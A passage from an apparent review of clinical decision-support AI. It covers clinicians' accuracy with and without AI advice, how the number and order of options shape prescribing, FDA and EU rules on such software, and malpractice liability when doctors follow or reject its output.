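Less experienced clinicians generally gain the most from good advice. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of ten studies of clinicians working with and without AI. In the table, sensitivity is the share of skin cancers clinicians identified, and specificity is the share of other lesions they correctly judged not to be cancer.

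| Clinicians | Sensitivity without AI | With AI | Specificity without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other medical professionals | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

With AI, the third group, which included primary care doctors, nurse practitioners and medical students, did about as well as dermatologists without it. But these averages combine results from right and wrong advice, and most of the studies took place in experimental settings. Only one of the 12 studies in the wider review, by Tschandl and colleagues, compared different displays.

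Inexperienced clinicians also tend to be the most vulnerable to wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists was 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, compared with 37 points for the most experienced. In the Japanese trial, interns wrote down only wrong diagnoses from the list in 25.0% of cases, residents in 12.5% and senior physicians in 9.4%. Only three interns saw the list, so their figure is very uncertain.

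How interns used the list may partly explain their errors. Most said they looked at it soon after reading the case, whereas most residents and senior physicians made their own diagnoses first. Hospitals could ask trainees to commit to a diagnosis before the software shows anything. It is unclear whether this would help. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion.

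In the skin experiment, participants with the least experience changed their diagnosis 26.0% of the time after seeing the software's output, compared with 14.7% for experts. The experts gained 13.4 points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis but nothing when they were confident, because their confident diagnoses were usually right. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the software or not use it.

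That rule needs more testing before hospitals adopt it. The researchers inferred participants' confidence from how quickly they answered, rather than asking them. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the antidepressant experiment, where clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to be more confident but less accurate. Even confident experts may occasionally be wrong, which is when a second opinion matters most.

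### Better models and real patients

Several of these experiments used software that is now old. The skin model dates from 2020, the Japanese lists from 2019 and 2020, and McDuff and colleagues compared AMIE with GPT-4. Newer models give wrong advice less often, at least on the tasks they were built for. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PanDerm, a model trained on more than 2 million images, improved clinicians' accuracy at diagnosing skin cancer by 11% and non-specialists' diagnoses across 128 skin conditions by 16.5%.

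Giving clinicians a better model does not guarantee that they will perform better. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI did better than those with conventional resources but not clearly better than the AI alone. Clinicians using AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, and clinicians in the antidepressant experiment did much worse than the highlighted recommendations.

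As models improve, under-reliance may become a larger source of error than over-reliance. The inexperienced radiologists rejected or misapplied about 20% of right suggestions and were wrong in about 80% of cases with a wrong one. The table shows what would happen if they kept responding the same way to a more accurate model.

| Suggestions that are right | Errors despite a right suggestion | Errors with a wrong suggestion | Overall accuracy |
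|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in the experiment after the first ten | 14 per 100 | 24 per 100 | 62% |
| 95% | 19 per 100 | 4 per 100 | 77% |

With the better model, radiologists would make more than four-fifths of their errors despite a right suggestion. A format that encouraged them to question the software would then address the smaller group of errors, those that follow wrong suggestions, and might add to the larger group. In reality, radiologists would probably learn to trust the better model, accept more of its right suggestions, and find its rare mistakes even harder to spot.

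Researchers could test how much the format matters by giving clinicians the same cases and the same model, showing some of them only its first choice and others the full scored list, and including a known number of wrong first choices. The 2026 sepsis experiment resembles this design, but it tested treatments in cases where the model was weak. A similar experiment on diagnosis, with a model that is right 90% or 95% of the time, would be more relevant to the software hospitals are likely to buy.

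Written cases would still leave out much of what doctors do when they disagree with software. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how the patient responds to fluid. One said if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would walk into the room, do those tests and then decide how much to give. In the experiment, the clinicians had to choose straight away. Treating real patients also involves interruptions, time pressure and the fear of doing harm, which could make doctors either more careful with wrong advice or more likely to accept it.

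## How the number and order of options change the choice

A list can change a doctor's prescription even when every score on it is accurate. Suppose that some doctors prefer ceftriaxone to gentamicin when the screen shows only those two. If the software adds ciprofloxacin, a few may switch to it, but none has a reason to switch from ceftriaxone to gentamicin. If doctors choose consistently, adding option z can therefore only lower the share who choose option x, or leave it the same:

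P(x chosen from x and y) ≥ P(x chosen from x, y and z)

The exception is when the new option gives the doctor information about the patient. Researchers have found doctors breaking this rule even when the new option gave no such information. Most of their experiments used questionnaires and no machine learning, so applying the results to scored lists is an inference.

### A second similar drug

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed cases to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 replied. One case was a patient with osteoarthritis. When the physicians could prescribe only one new drug, 28% prescribed nothing new. When they could choose between two, 47% prescribed nothing new. This breaks the rule that adding an option should not make an existing option more popular. Redelmeier and Shafir think that some physicians found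 it hard to decide between the drugs and so avoided the decision. They found similar inconsistencies among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about carotid artery surgery.

The osteoarthritis result has not replicated well. Roswarski repeated the case with 190 physicians in *Human decision-making in medicine*. Altinger, Maher and colleagues used an updated version with 402 US physicians in a 2024 experiment, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*.

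| Experiment | Prescribed when offered one drug | Prescribed when offered two |
|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski | No difference | No difference |
| Altinger and colleagues | 57.5% | 67.8% |

Altinger and colleagues also tested a case closer to decision support. A patient with back pain asks for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggests one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. When the alert named one drug, 30.5% of physicians switched. When it named two, three or four, 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2% switched, respectively.

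This increase doesn't break the rule, because a physician who dislikes one drug may accept another. If so, however, a third and fourth drug should also have increased switching. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have seen several anti-inflammatories as an implicit recommendation for that type of drug. Careless clicking could also increase switching on longer lists, since someone who picks at random will switch half the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two. The researchers excluded people who answered too fast or failed attention checks, but their two groups were oddly unbalanced, with women making up 58% of one and 41% of the other.

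The 1995 result is therefore a poor reason to leave a second good drug off a list. Redelmeier and Shafir themselves called the psychological factors "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", according to Stanford University News Service.

Doctors may be able to cope with long lists of options. In *The Impact of Choice Architecture on Sepsis Fluid Resuscitation Decisions*, Mansoori, Clark and colleagues (2022) asked physicians how much fluid to give a patient with septic shock and a history of heart failure. Of the physicians shown 6 options, 64.1% chose less than the guidelines recommend, compared with 48.4% of those shown 25. The physicians shown 25 options took about twice as long to answer (a median of 57 seconds instead of 28) but reported less stress.

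The longer list may have made the physicians think harder, but the improvement could also be due to chance. The researchers' test treated the 64.1% as exact, although it came from only 64 physicians, and an ordinary comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.08. The evidence for the extra time is much stronger, and a doctor treating septic shock may not have that time.

### An inferior option

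An option that hardly anyone chooses can still affect the choice between the others. Suppose drug A works better and drug B has fewer side effects. If the list adds a third drug that resembles B but is slightly worse in every way, clinicians may choose B more often because it is clearly better than the third drug. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the third drug a decoy.

In *Are More Options Always Better?* (Schwartz and Chapman, 1999), 40 internal medicine residents chose medications for three written cases. Adding an inferior drug to the options could make one of the original drugs more popular. This is evidence that medical training doesn't prevent the effect, but the group was too small to show how often it would matter in a clinic.

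The invented antibiotic list contains a possible decoy, ciprofloxacin. Ceftriaxone dominates it, meaning that ceftriaxone has both a higher score and smaller overall drawbacks. Meropenem and gentamicin do not dominate ciprofloxacin, because both have greater drawbacks than it does. If the attraction effect also occurs with lists like this one, ciprofloxacin will make ceftriaxone look better. That would help the stable patient, for whom ceftriaxone is the best choice, but harm the deteriorating patient, who needs meropenem.

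Research on consumers gives some reason to expect the attraction effect with scored lists. *The Limits of Attraction* found the effect when numbers described the products, but not in 19 studies where people could see or experience at least one of the features directly. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) describes doubts about how widely the effect applies. A scored list consists mostly of numbers, so it resembles the experiments in which the effect appeared. But a doctor who has treated hundreds of patients with ceftriaxone knows far more about the drug than its score, which should weaken the effect.

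### Several options under one heading

Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues (2015), in *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set*, gave 84 primary care providers in the Chicago area seven written cases of respiratory infection. Each case came with a menu of treatments in one of two randomly chosen layouts. When the patient did not need antibiotics, one layout listed each over-the-counter medicine separately and grouped the prescription drugs together, while the other did the reverse. When the patient needed antibiotics, one layout grouped the broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria, and the other grouped the narrow-spectrum ones.

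Both layouts offered the same treatments, but providers chose the more aggressive ones 11.5 percentage points less often when the menu grouped those together (95% CI 2.9 to 20.1), so the effect could be small or very large. Only about half of the providers who received the questionnaire replied, and written cases may exaggerate a menu's influence. Still, the layout probably caused the difference, because assignment was random.

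A provider may take a treatment's separate line as a hint that the treatment is normal, or may notice it more easily there. Either could happen on a scored list. A screen that showed meropenem on its own line and grouped the other three antibiotics under "narrower drugs" might increase the use of meropenem without changing any scores.

### Extra orders from a recommender

OrderRex, a research system from Stanford, suggests tests and treatments for hospital patients much as an online shop suggests products. It learned from the records of more than 74,000 patients which orders tend to occur together. Its screen shows up to ten common orders, ranked by how likely a doctor is to place them next, and up to ten less common ones that are unusually frequent in similar cases. Both lists change as the doctor adds orders.

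Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020), in *OrderRex clinical user testing*, asked 43 physicians to treat five simulated patients each, with conditions such as meningitis and a blood clot in the lung. Each physician had OrderRex's suggestions for three patients, chosen at random, but not for the other two. A panel of four physicians scored each clinical order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate).

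| | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Estimated effect (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per order | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.20) |
| Orders per case | 15 | 16 | +9% (+1% to +17%) |
| Orders with a positive score | 11 | 12 | +8% (−0.4% to +17%) |
| Orders with a zero or negative score | 2 | 3 | −1% (−19% to +22%) |
| Total score | 82 | 91 | +6% (+1% to +12%) |

The first two columns are medians, and the estimates account for differences between physicians and cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Usability of a Machine-Learning Clinical Order Recommender System Interface*, gives averages of 15.7 orders per case without suggestions and 17.3 with them.

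Physicians therefore placed more orders of about the same average quality. Most of the extra orders seem to be ones the panel approved of, but the trial could easily have missed an increase of 10% or 20% in unhelpful orders. In one of the five cases no possible order had a negative score, and in another only one did.

An appropriate order can also be unnecessary. The panel gave points to each distinct order, so a physician could score higher by ordering five sensible tests when three would have been enough to make the diagnosis. The total score rose by 6% while orders rose by 9%, which suggests that the extra orders earned, on average, about two-thirds as many points as the others. This estimate is very uncertain, and repeated orders lower it because they count as orders but earn no points. The panel members also co-wrote the paper, and their individual scores agreed only moderately before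 discussion.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that even one extra order per case could be expensive across a health system. It can also harm patients, since every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. But doctors sometimes forget useful orders, and a list can remind them. A better trial would follow real patients and count missed diagnoses and unnecessary procedures.

Showing several options carries the greatest risk of adding care when doctors can accept more than one at once, as with blood tests and scans. A doctor who wants to prescribe one antidepressant will usually replace the first choice rather than prescribe several.

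### First place and default options

Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether doctors choose the first option because of its position. In the virtual primary care visits, clinicians usually chose the top diagnosis, but the software had put it first because it seemed the most likely. A proper test would show the same options with the same scores and change only their order.

Order menus provide some evidence that an option's position affects what doctors select. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, describes a hospital system where doctors who wanted a scan of the abdomen and pelvis often ordered one of the abdomen alone, which came first alphabetically. The developers added a space to the name of the combined scan, which moved it to the top. Nordic's *Choice architecture to the rescue*, a consultancy's blog post about what seems to be the same change, reports that inappropriate scans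 fell from 11% to 5%. These doctors probably knew which scan they wanted and clicked the wrong line, so the result is a reason to design menus carefully but not evidence that position changes which drug a doctor prefers.

Depending on how the antibiotic list is sorted, any of three drugs can come first. The table uses the earlier figures to show how much the average expected loss rises if one doctor in five takes the first drug and the rest choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

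| Sorted by | First drug | Extra loss, stable patient | Extra loss, deteriorating patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Meropenem | 0.2 | 0 |
| Generic name | Ceftriaxone | 0 | 4.6 |
| Brand name (Cipro, Garamycin, Merrem, Rocephin) | Ciprofloxacin | 2.8 | 12.2 |
| Expected loss | Ceftriaxone if stable, meropenem if deteriorating | 0 | 0 |

Alphabetical order favours drugs whose names come early in the alphabet, though it may seem neutral. Sorting by score does little harm in this example because meropenem is almost as good as ceftriaxone for the stable patient. Sorting by expected loss gives the best order, but only if the software has accurate information about how ill the patient is and the designers have weighed the drawbacks sensibly. If the software classified the deteriorating patient as stable, it would put ceftriaxone first and do as much harm as sorting alphabetically by generic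 name.

Preselecting an option has a much larger effect than listing it first, at least for routine orders. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a hospital that wanted more platelet counts after blood transfusions. Doctors ordered the test for 7% of patients before the hospital made it the default, 59.4% while it was the default, and 7.5% after the hospital removed the default. This reversal is strong evidence that the default caused the change.

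Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, by contrast, often ignored the highlighted drug. One reason may be that they still had to choose a drug themselves, whereas a default takes effect unless the doctor removes it. Doctors also have less reason to resist a cheap blood test than a drug that a patient may take for months. Even so, a scored list with the top drug already ticked is more like a single recommendation than a set of options, so designers should tick a drug in advance only when they would be willing to recommend it alone.

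### Small gaps between scores

The difference between scores of 0.81 and 0.80 is usually too small to matter, but a doctor may still treat the first drug as the better one. No experiment seems to have directly measured how often this happens with treatment scores. The participants in the skin-lesion experiment responded to large gaps, but nobody knows how small a gap has to be before doctors ignore it.

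Numbers may also influence what doctors believe more than what they do. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, showed that irrelevant high or low numbers strongly affected doctors' probability estimates, but their treatment choices did not differ. A score is supposed to be relevant, so it may influence treatment more than those numbers did.

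Rounding can hide meaningless gaps between scores, but it can also make the scores misleading. To one decimal place, the four antibiotics score 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Meropenem looks certain to work, and gentamicin and ceftriaxone look equal despite a difference of five percentage points. Rounding can also widen a gap, as when 0.86 and 0.84 become 0.9 and 0.8.

Bars make it easier to see that two options are close, provided the scale starts at zero. If it starts at 0.7, meropenem's bar is 75% longer than ceftriaxone's, though its score is only 14% higher. The consumer research suggests that replacing numbers with pictures might also weaken the attraction effect, but those studies used products that people could see or experience, and a bar chart of probabilities still displays quantities. Researchers would need to compare how clinicians choose when the same scores are shown as bars and as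 numbers.

### Grouping, hiding and asking first

Designers could group near-equivalent options under a heading such as "little difference expected". For the stable patient, the group would contain ceftriaxone, gentamicin and meropenem, whose expected losses are within a point of each other. Ciprofloxacin would appear separately. The doctor could then choose within the group based on the patient's kidney function or preferences, rather than on a one-point difference.

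The experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues suggests that if the three good drugs shared one line and ciprofloxacin had its own, more doctors might choose ciprofloxacin, the worst of the four. Each drug in the group should therefore have its own line. The evidence for grouping is also indirect, and designers still have to decide which differences in expected loss count as small.

Hiding dominated options would shorten the list and remove possible decoys, but evidence that decoys affect doctors is limited, and hiding an option can strongly affect what doctors choose. In *The effect of a test ordering software intervention*, a randomised trial with family physicians, researchers removed some tests from a shortcut menu. Orders for these tests fell from 31.3 to 13.9 per 100 consultations among physicians with the new menu, and from 33.8 to 30.8 in the control group. The new software also advised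 physicians on which tests were worthwhile, so the shorter menu may not explain the whole fall.

That effect is useful if the hidden options are bad for nearly everyone, but some patients may need ciprofloxacin, such as those who are allergic to ceftriaxone or want to go home with tablets. An option is dominated only on the properties that the software compares. It would be safer to put dominated options behind a "show all" button and bring them back automatically when the patient's record rules out the drug that dominates them. The button adds a click, and some doctors will not use it.

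Software can also ask clinicians for their own choice before it shows the list. A doctor who has already decided on ceftriaxone is presumably less likely to choose another drug because of its position or heading. The main evidence comes from diagnosis. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, a 2002 study of a diagnostic program called ISABEL, paediatricians and medical students recorded their decisions about simulated patients before and immediately after seeing the program's suggestions. The study could show how their decisions changed, but because everyone answered first, it could not show whether answering first led to better decisions than seeing the list at the start. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped with diagnosis whether its opinion came first or second.

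Asking doctors to choose before they see the list takes time, which could delay treatment in an emergency and is a nuisance if required for every routine prescription. Doctors may also defend a choice once they have entered it, even when the list is right. A hospital could start with decisions that are important but not urgent, such as a first antidepressant, and randomly assign clinicians to answer before or after seeing the list. The recorded first choices would also show how often the list changed a decision, which a hospital cannot learn from the final prescription alone.

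## Regulation and liability

From 2022 to 2026, American developers had a legal reason to show several options, whatever the effect on doctors. They could often sell software without FDA review if it listed several treatments, but usually not if it named only one.

### Which software counts as a medical device

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device under US law. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support. As the FDA explains, exempt software must meet four criteria:

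1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

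The output format doesn't affect whether the FDA treats image-reading software as a device. The FDA's examples of devices include a program that ranks possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image. The skin-lesion network would therefore be a device whether it showed seven scores or one diagnosis. The format does matter for software that works from symptoms, records and test results, such as the diabetes dashboard.

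The exemption also covers only software for professionals. A version of PETRUSHKA that patients used on their own would be a device.

### From a required list to a permitted single answer

The FDA (2022) interpreted "recommendations" narrowly in its September guidance. Software exempt from regulation as a device could offer options, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A program could therefore be exempt if it ranked several chemotherapy drugs, but not if it named only one.

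The FDA's reason for the rule was that it thought a single output would encourage automation bias. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, points out that the only evidence the FDA cited was a 2004 paper from an aerospace engineering conference. That is thin support for a rule about medical software, and the later sepsis experiment did not support the rule either. Danzis and Dworkin report that developers also complained that they had to invent alternatives.

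On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the guidance, and on January 29 issued a slightly corrected version. In the new version, a specific output still fails the criterion on recommendations. But if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA intends not to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion). The FDA also dropped the claim that a single output makes automation bias more likely, and now discusses automation bias under the criterion on independent review.

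Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, stress that such software is still a device that the FDA is choosing not to regulate. For developers, the result is the same as if it were not a device, until the FDA changes its policy. Cooley's summary, that software with a single recommendation "can be considered non-device", goes further than the FDA's text.

The change does not extend to software intended for urgent decisions, which the FDA still regulates because it thinks a doctor making one is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that predicts long-term heart risk from a few routine measurements can qualify for enforcement discretion, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. The need for speed is therefore a reason for the FDA to review the software first, even though it is also one of the best clinical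 arguments for a single recommendation.

### When only one option is appropriate

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers therefore don't know how far the new policy extends. The regulatory consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* interprets the policy to mean that the FDA still expects a list of every appropriate option but accepts that some lists will have one item. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes the test as whether the recommendation is the only "clinically plausible" option, which would be stricter because a treatment can be plausible without being a good choice.

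The FDA's examples help more with diagnosis than with treatment. Software may present a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". A developer could apply this test with calibrated probabilities, showing one disease when its probability is close to 100% and a list otherwise. But the FDA gives no threshold for "highly improbable", and a torn aorta is so dangerous that the software should list it even at a 5% probability.

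Two of the treatment examples are harder to reconcile with the rule: the program that recommends a single antibiotic, and one that draws up a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes account of the patient's preferences. Many such patients have several reasonable treatments, and preferences matter mainly when there is a choice. The FDA may assume that the software recommends a treatment only when no other is appropriate, or it may apply the rule loosely.

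Penicillin for syphilis in pregnancy would pass under any interpretation. Ceftriaxone for the hypothetical kidney infection probably would not, because gentamicin and meropenem are also defensible.

In practice, the developer decides first, because software under enforcement discretion can reach the market without FDA review, though the FDA can disagree later. Hardian Health asks how a manufacturer would justify its decision. A guideline that recommends only one treatment would be good evidence. A large gap between a model's top two scores would be much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model scored one option well above the others.

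Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since poorly validated software could harm patients. The policy could also be challenged in court. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which its own rules normally require for major changes. Developers who rely on the policy should check that it is still in force.

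### Ranked lists with numbers

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, adding numbers to a list could change its legal status. A prioritised list of diagnoses or treatments met the criterion on recommendations, but a "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" did not, because the FDA treated it as a specific output. A list that ranked pneumonia above bronchitis could therefore be exempt, but might lose the exemption if it showed 0.70 and 0.20 beside the names. It was less clear whether treatment scores failed the criterion, because the chance that ceftriaxone works is not the risk of a disease.

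In 2026, the FDA deleted the sentence about risk scores from its guidance. The new guidance lists several scores as examples of enforcement discretion, such as one for the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant. But it gives no example of a list of options with a probability beside each.

The table applies to software that does not analyse images or signals, is not for urgent decisions, and lets the doctor review the basis for its output.

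| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis or treatment | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements if no other option is appropriate |
| Ranked list without numbers | Exempt | Exempt |
| Risk score for one disease | Device | No general rule; some examples receive enforcement discretion |
| List with a probability beside each option | Not addressed directly; probably a device if the numbers are disease probabilities | Not addressed directly; probably exempt |

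A scored list of options is probably exempt, because the FDA still accepts prioritised lists and has removed the sentence that counted against probabilities. This is an inference, so a cautious developer would want the FDA to confirm it. Enforcement discretion may not be available as a fallback, because the FDA offers it when only one option is appropriate, and a scored list usually has several appropriate options.

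Cooley adds to the uncertainty by including software that "predicts a patient's response to clinical intervention" among regulated devices. That description would cover most scored lists of treatments. However, the FDA's list of device examples has no such general entry, and the lung transplant example suggests that Cooley's classification is too broad.

The criterion on independent review may be a bigger obstacle than the scores. The FDA describes two programs that rank treatments using the results of past clinical studies. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and is exempt from regulation as a device. It gives doctors the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The other ranks treatments for depression without doing these things, so it is a device.

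Aifred's antidepressant list would be hard to present in a way that qualifies for the exemption, because its scores come from a neural network trained on 21 studies. No single study explains why escitalopram scores 42% for a particular patient. The FDA does not exclude machine learning, but it asks for a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the validation results, including how well the software works for different groups of patients. Calibration results would fit in this summary.

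A large training dataset does not make up for missing explanations. In another example, software trained on 100,000 cases lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The software counts as a medical device because the doctor can't tell which information it used, which factors mattered most or whether the training patients were similar to the doctor's own.

### The European rules

The EU has no equivalent incentive to show a list. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally at least a class IIa device, which an outside body must assess before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Classification depends on what the information is used for, so a scored list and a single recommendation for the same decision would normally be in the same class.

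The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article does not require systems to show a list of options. Berz (2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*) notes that Article 13 also requires instructions that state the system's expected accuracy and how the developer tested it.

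Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. The later date is intended for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### Choosing a lower-scored option

A scored list can leave a record that the doctor saw a higher-scored option and chose another. Suppose the stable patient's doctor chooses ceftriaxone (0.86) over meropenem (0.98). If the scores are accurate, the infection will resist ceftriaxone in 14 of 100 such patients, and meropenem would have worked against the bacterium in at least 12 of those 14. In most failures, the record would therefore show that the doctor passed over a higher-scored drug that would have worked, even though ceftriaxone was the best choice given the information available.

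In England, under the 1957 case *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if the outcome is bad. *Bolitho*, decided in 1997, added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Many doctors would avoid meropenem in a stable patient to limit antibiotic resistance, so a doctor who did so would probably have a good defence.

The patient must also prove that negligence caused the harm. The culture result could make that easier by showing that meropenem would have been active. But it could not show that choosing ceftriaxone two days earlier was unreasonable.

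Berz argues that doctors are not negligent merely for declining to follow software that outperforms the average doctor. Beating the average does not show that the software is better than a particular doctor or right about a particular patient. Software can also improve results overall while doing worse for types of patients who were rare in its training data. Doctors cannot reasonably have a duty to follow advice they have no way to question.

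In Berz's view, a doctor could have a duty to follow the software if it has regulatory approval, suits the patient, gives output the doctor can interpret and is endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England. Even then, a doctor who departed from its advice would not automatically be negligent, but would need to give a good clinical reason.

This is a sensible account of current law, but the argument from averages will weaken if software improves. A doctor can reasonably doubt a program that beats 55% of doctors, but has much less reason to doubt one that beats 99% of them on similar patients. Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz cites, expect malpractice law to require diagnostic machines in some fields once they are demonstrably better. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) also warn that courts could eventually regard failing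 to adopt such tools as harmful.

A scored list makes it less clear what counts as following the software's advice. A doctor who overrides "give meropenem" has rejected that advice, whereas one who picks ceftriaxone from a list has chosen an option that the software gave an 86% chance of working. This could help the doctor's defence, particularly if the list includes a note that the scores leave out resistance and side effects. The same choice will look more like a rejection if the screen labels meropenem "most appropriate".

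Doctors can protect themselves with a short note giving their reasons, such as "stable, no risk factors for resistance, avoiding broad-spectrum drug". Berz recommends recording how the doctor accepted, changed or set aside the output. Hospitals should also save the options and scores the doctor saw, because a later version of the model may produce different ones. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information it controlled.

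Berz also thinks that a score alone, such as "malignancy risk: 0.72", gives doctors too little information. A better display would add the main reasons for the score, its margin of error and a warning if the patient is unlike those in the training data. A doctor who chose a lower-scored option because of such a warning would have an obvious reason to record.

A list can also affect what the doctor needs to tell the patient. UK law requires doctors to explain material risks and alternatives. If Emma's doctor saw that sertraline had a 25% chance of causing sexual dysfunction, compared with 5% for bupropion, the doctor would find it hard to justify not telling her. The duty exists without the software, but the list would be evidence that the doctor had the figures available.

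### Claims against the developer

Patients may find it hard to sue the company that made the software. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, in medicine and elsewhere. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability law because software is not tangible. In most states, the patient must also show that a safer design was reasonably possible, which is difficult without knowing how the model works. FDA clearance can also block some claims.

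*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) shows how doctors can be blamed when software is wrong. Heart-screening software mistakenly gave a "normal" result for a young patient whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The doctors relied on it, and the patient died within weeks. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the software or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement left the final decision to doctors.

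This is the "liability sink" problem that Lawton and colleagues describe. Showing a list would not solve it and might make it worse, because the developer could argue that the right option was on the screen and the doctor failed to choose it. Hospitals have some power to prevent this, and Mello and Guha advise them to negotiate contracts that make developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for misusing it.

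UK product liability law has a similar gap. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is doubtful whether downloaded software qualifies. Even if it does, one inappropriate option with a high score would not prove a defect, because 14% of the options that a perfectly calibrated model scores at 0.86 will be inappropriate.

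The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have gone beyond product liability.

### Experiments with mock jurors

US experiments suggest that doctors who follow unusual advice from software do not expose themselves to more blame than if they reject it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

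The same three researchers later worked on *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the US evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI recommendations. The paper's randomised study extends the question to countries where court-appointed experts, rather than jurors, determine liability. As its title indicates, the paper concludes that following the advice can reduce liability.

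Other experiments concern missed diagnoses. In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The first two results below are for the brain bleed and come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The third comes from *AI Radiology Reduces Errors and Transparency Reduces Lawsuits* by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

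| What the AI did | Mock jurors who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI in the story | Just over 56% |
| Missed the abnormality too | 50% |
| Found the abnormality | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but blame rose by about 17 percentage points when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI and fell by about six when the radiologist had agreed with a wrong one. This gives doctors a reason to follow software even when they doubt it, which could increase over-reliance.

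Participants judged radiologists who had disagreed with an AI less harshly when told how often it made errors, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. A scored list might have a similar effect, because it shows that the software was uncertain. If a doctor chose ceftriaxone, a jury that learned it had scored 0.86 and meropenem 0.98 might be more forgiving than one that learned only that the software had recommended meropenem. But the jury might instead focus on the higher score and ask why the doctor ignored it.

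In a later experiment by the same team, the AI flagged the brain bleed but the radiologist missed it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the scan was read only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when it was read twice. This may be another reason to ask doctors to record their own choice before they see a list, since the record would show that they had considered the patient twice. But a doctor who kept a wrong first choice after seeing a better option might look stubborn.

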